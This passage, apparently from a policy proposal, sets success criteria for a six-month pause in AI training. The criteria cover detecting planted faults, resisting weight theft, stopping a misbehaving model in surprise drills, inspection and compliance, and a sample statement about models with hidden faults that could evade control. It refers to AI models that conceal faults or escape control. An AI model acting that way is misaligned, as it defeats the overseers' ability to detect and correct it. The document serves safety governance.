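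1. **Research:** Safety researchers found 6 of 20 planted faults in June. They have to find at least 14 of 20 new ones in December.
2. **Security:** Outside attackers reached the model weights at three of the five companies in June. With the same time and budget, they have to fail at all five in December, and each company has to stop a misbehaving model within ten minutes in a surprise drill.
3. **Capabilities:** The best internal models gain no more than one month's worth of normal progress on private tests.
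4. **Institutions:** By December, an inspectorate has staff, legal powers and two years of funding. The examiner checks a year later whether it is still working.
5. **Compliance:** Inspectors account for at least 97% of chip time at every company and find no forbidden training run.

The pause succeeds only if it meets the compliance criterion and at least three of the other criteria. If it succeeds, companies may resume in January, but for the first year no training run may use more than twice the computing power of the largest run before the pause. If it fails because the work went badly, training resumes under the same limit and the sponsors publish the failure. A company that cheats pays a large fine and waits three months longer than the others to resume.

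If the examiner can't reach a verdict, the pause continues for another three months, but only once. After that, companies may resume training with runs no larger than their last. If the tests find a serious fault in a model, nobody may use or train that model until it passes stricter tests than the ones it failed. Other companies must check their own models for the same fault before they resume.

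The sponsors also publish in June what they will say if the examiner finds no dangerous fault. Suppose that by December the tests catch 17 of the 20 planted faults. A clean result would then reduce the sponsors' estimate from 10% to a little under 2%, and their statement might read:

> In June we thought there was a 10% chance that one of today's models had a hidden fault that would let it evade control. The examiner found none, using tests that caught 17 of 20 planted faults. We now think the chance is about 2%. We were more worried about these models than we needed to be. We can't conclude from this that the next generation will be safe, so companies will have to run the same tests on it. The pause was expensive, and the examiner's report lists what the pause produced and which targets it missed. We will not ask for an extension.

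If the tests catch only 8 of 20, the sponsors have to state instead that the examiner found no danger but would probably have missed any, that the pause did not meet its research target, and that six months were not enough to learn whether the models were safe. Training would still resume in January if the pause had met its other targets.
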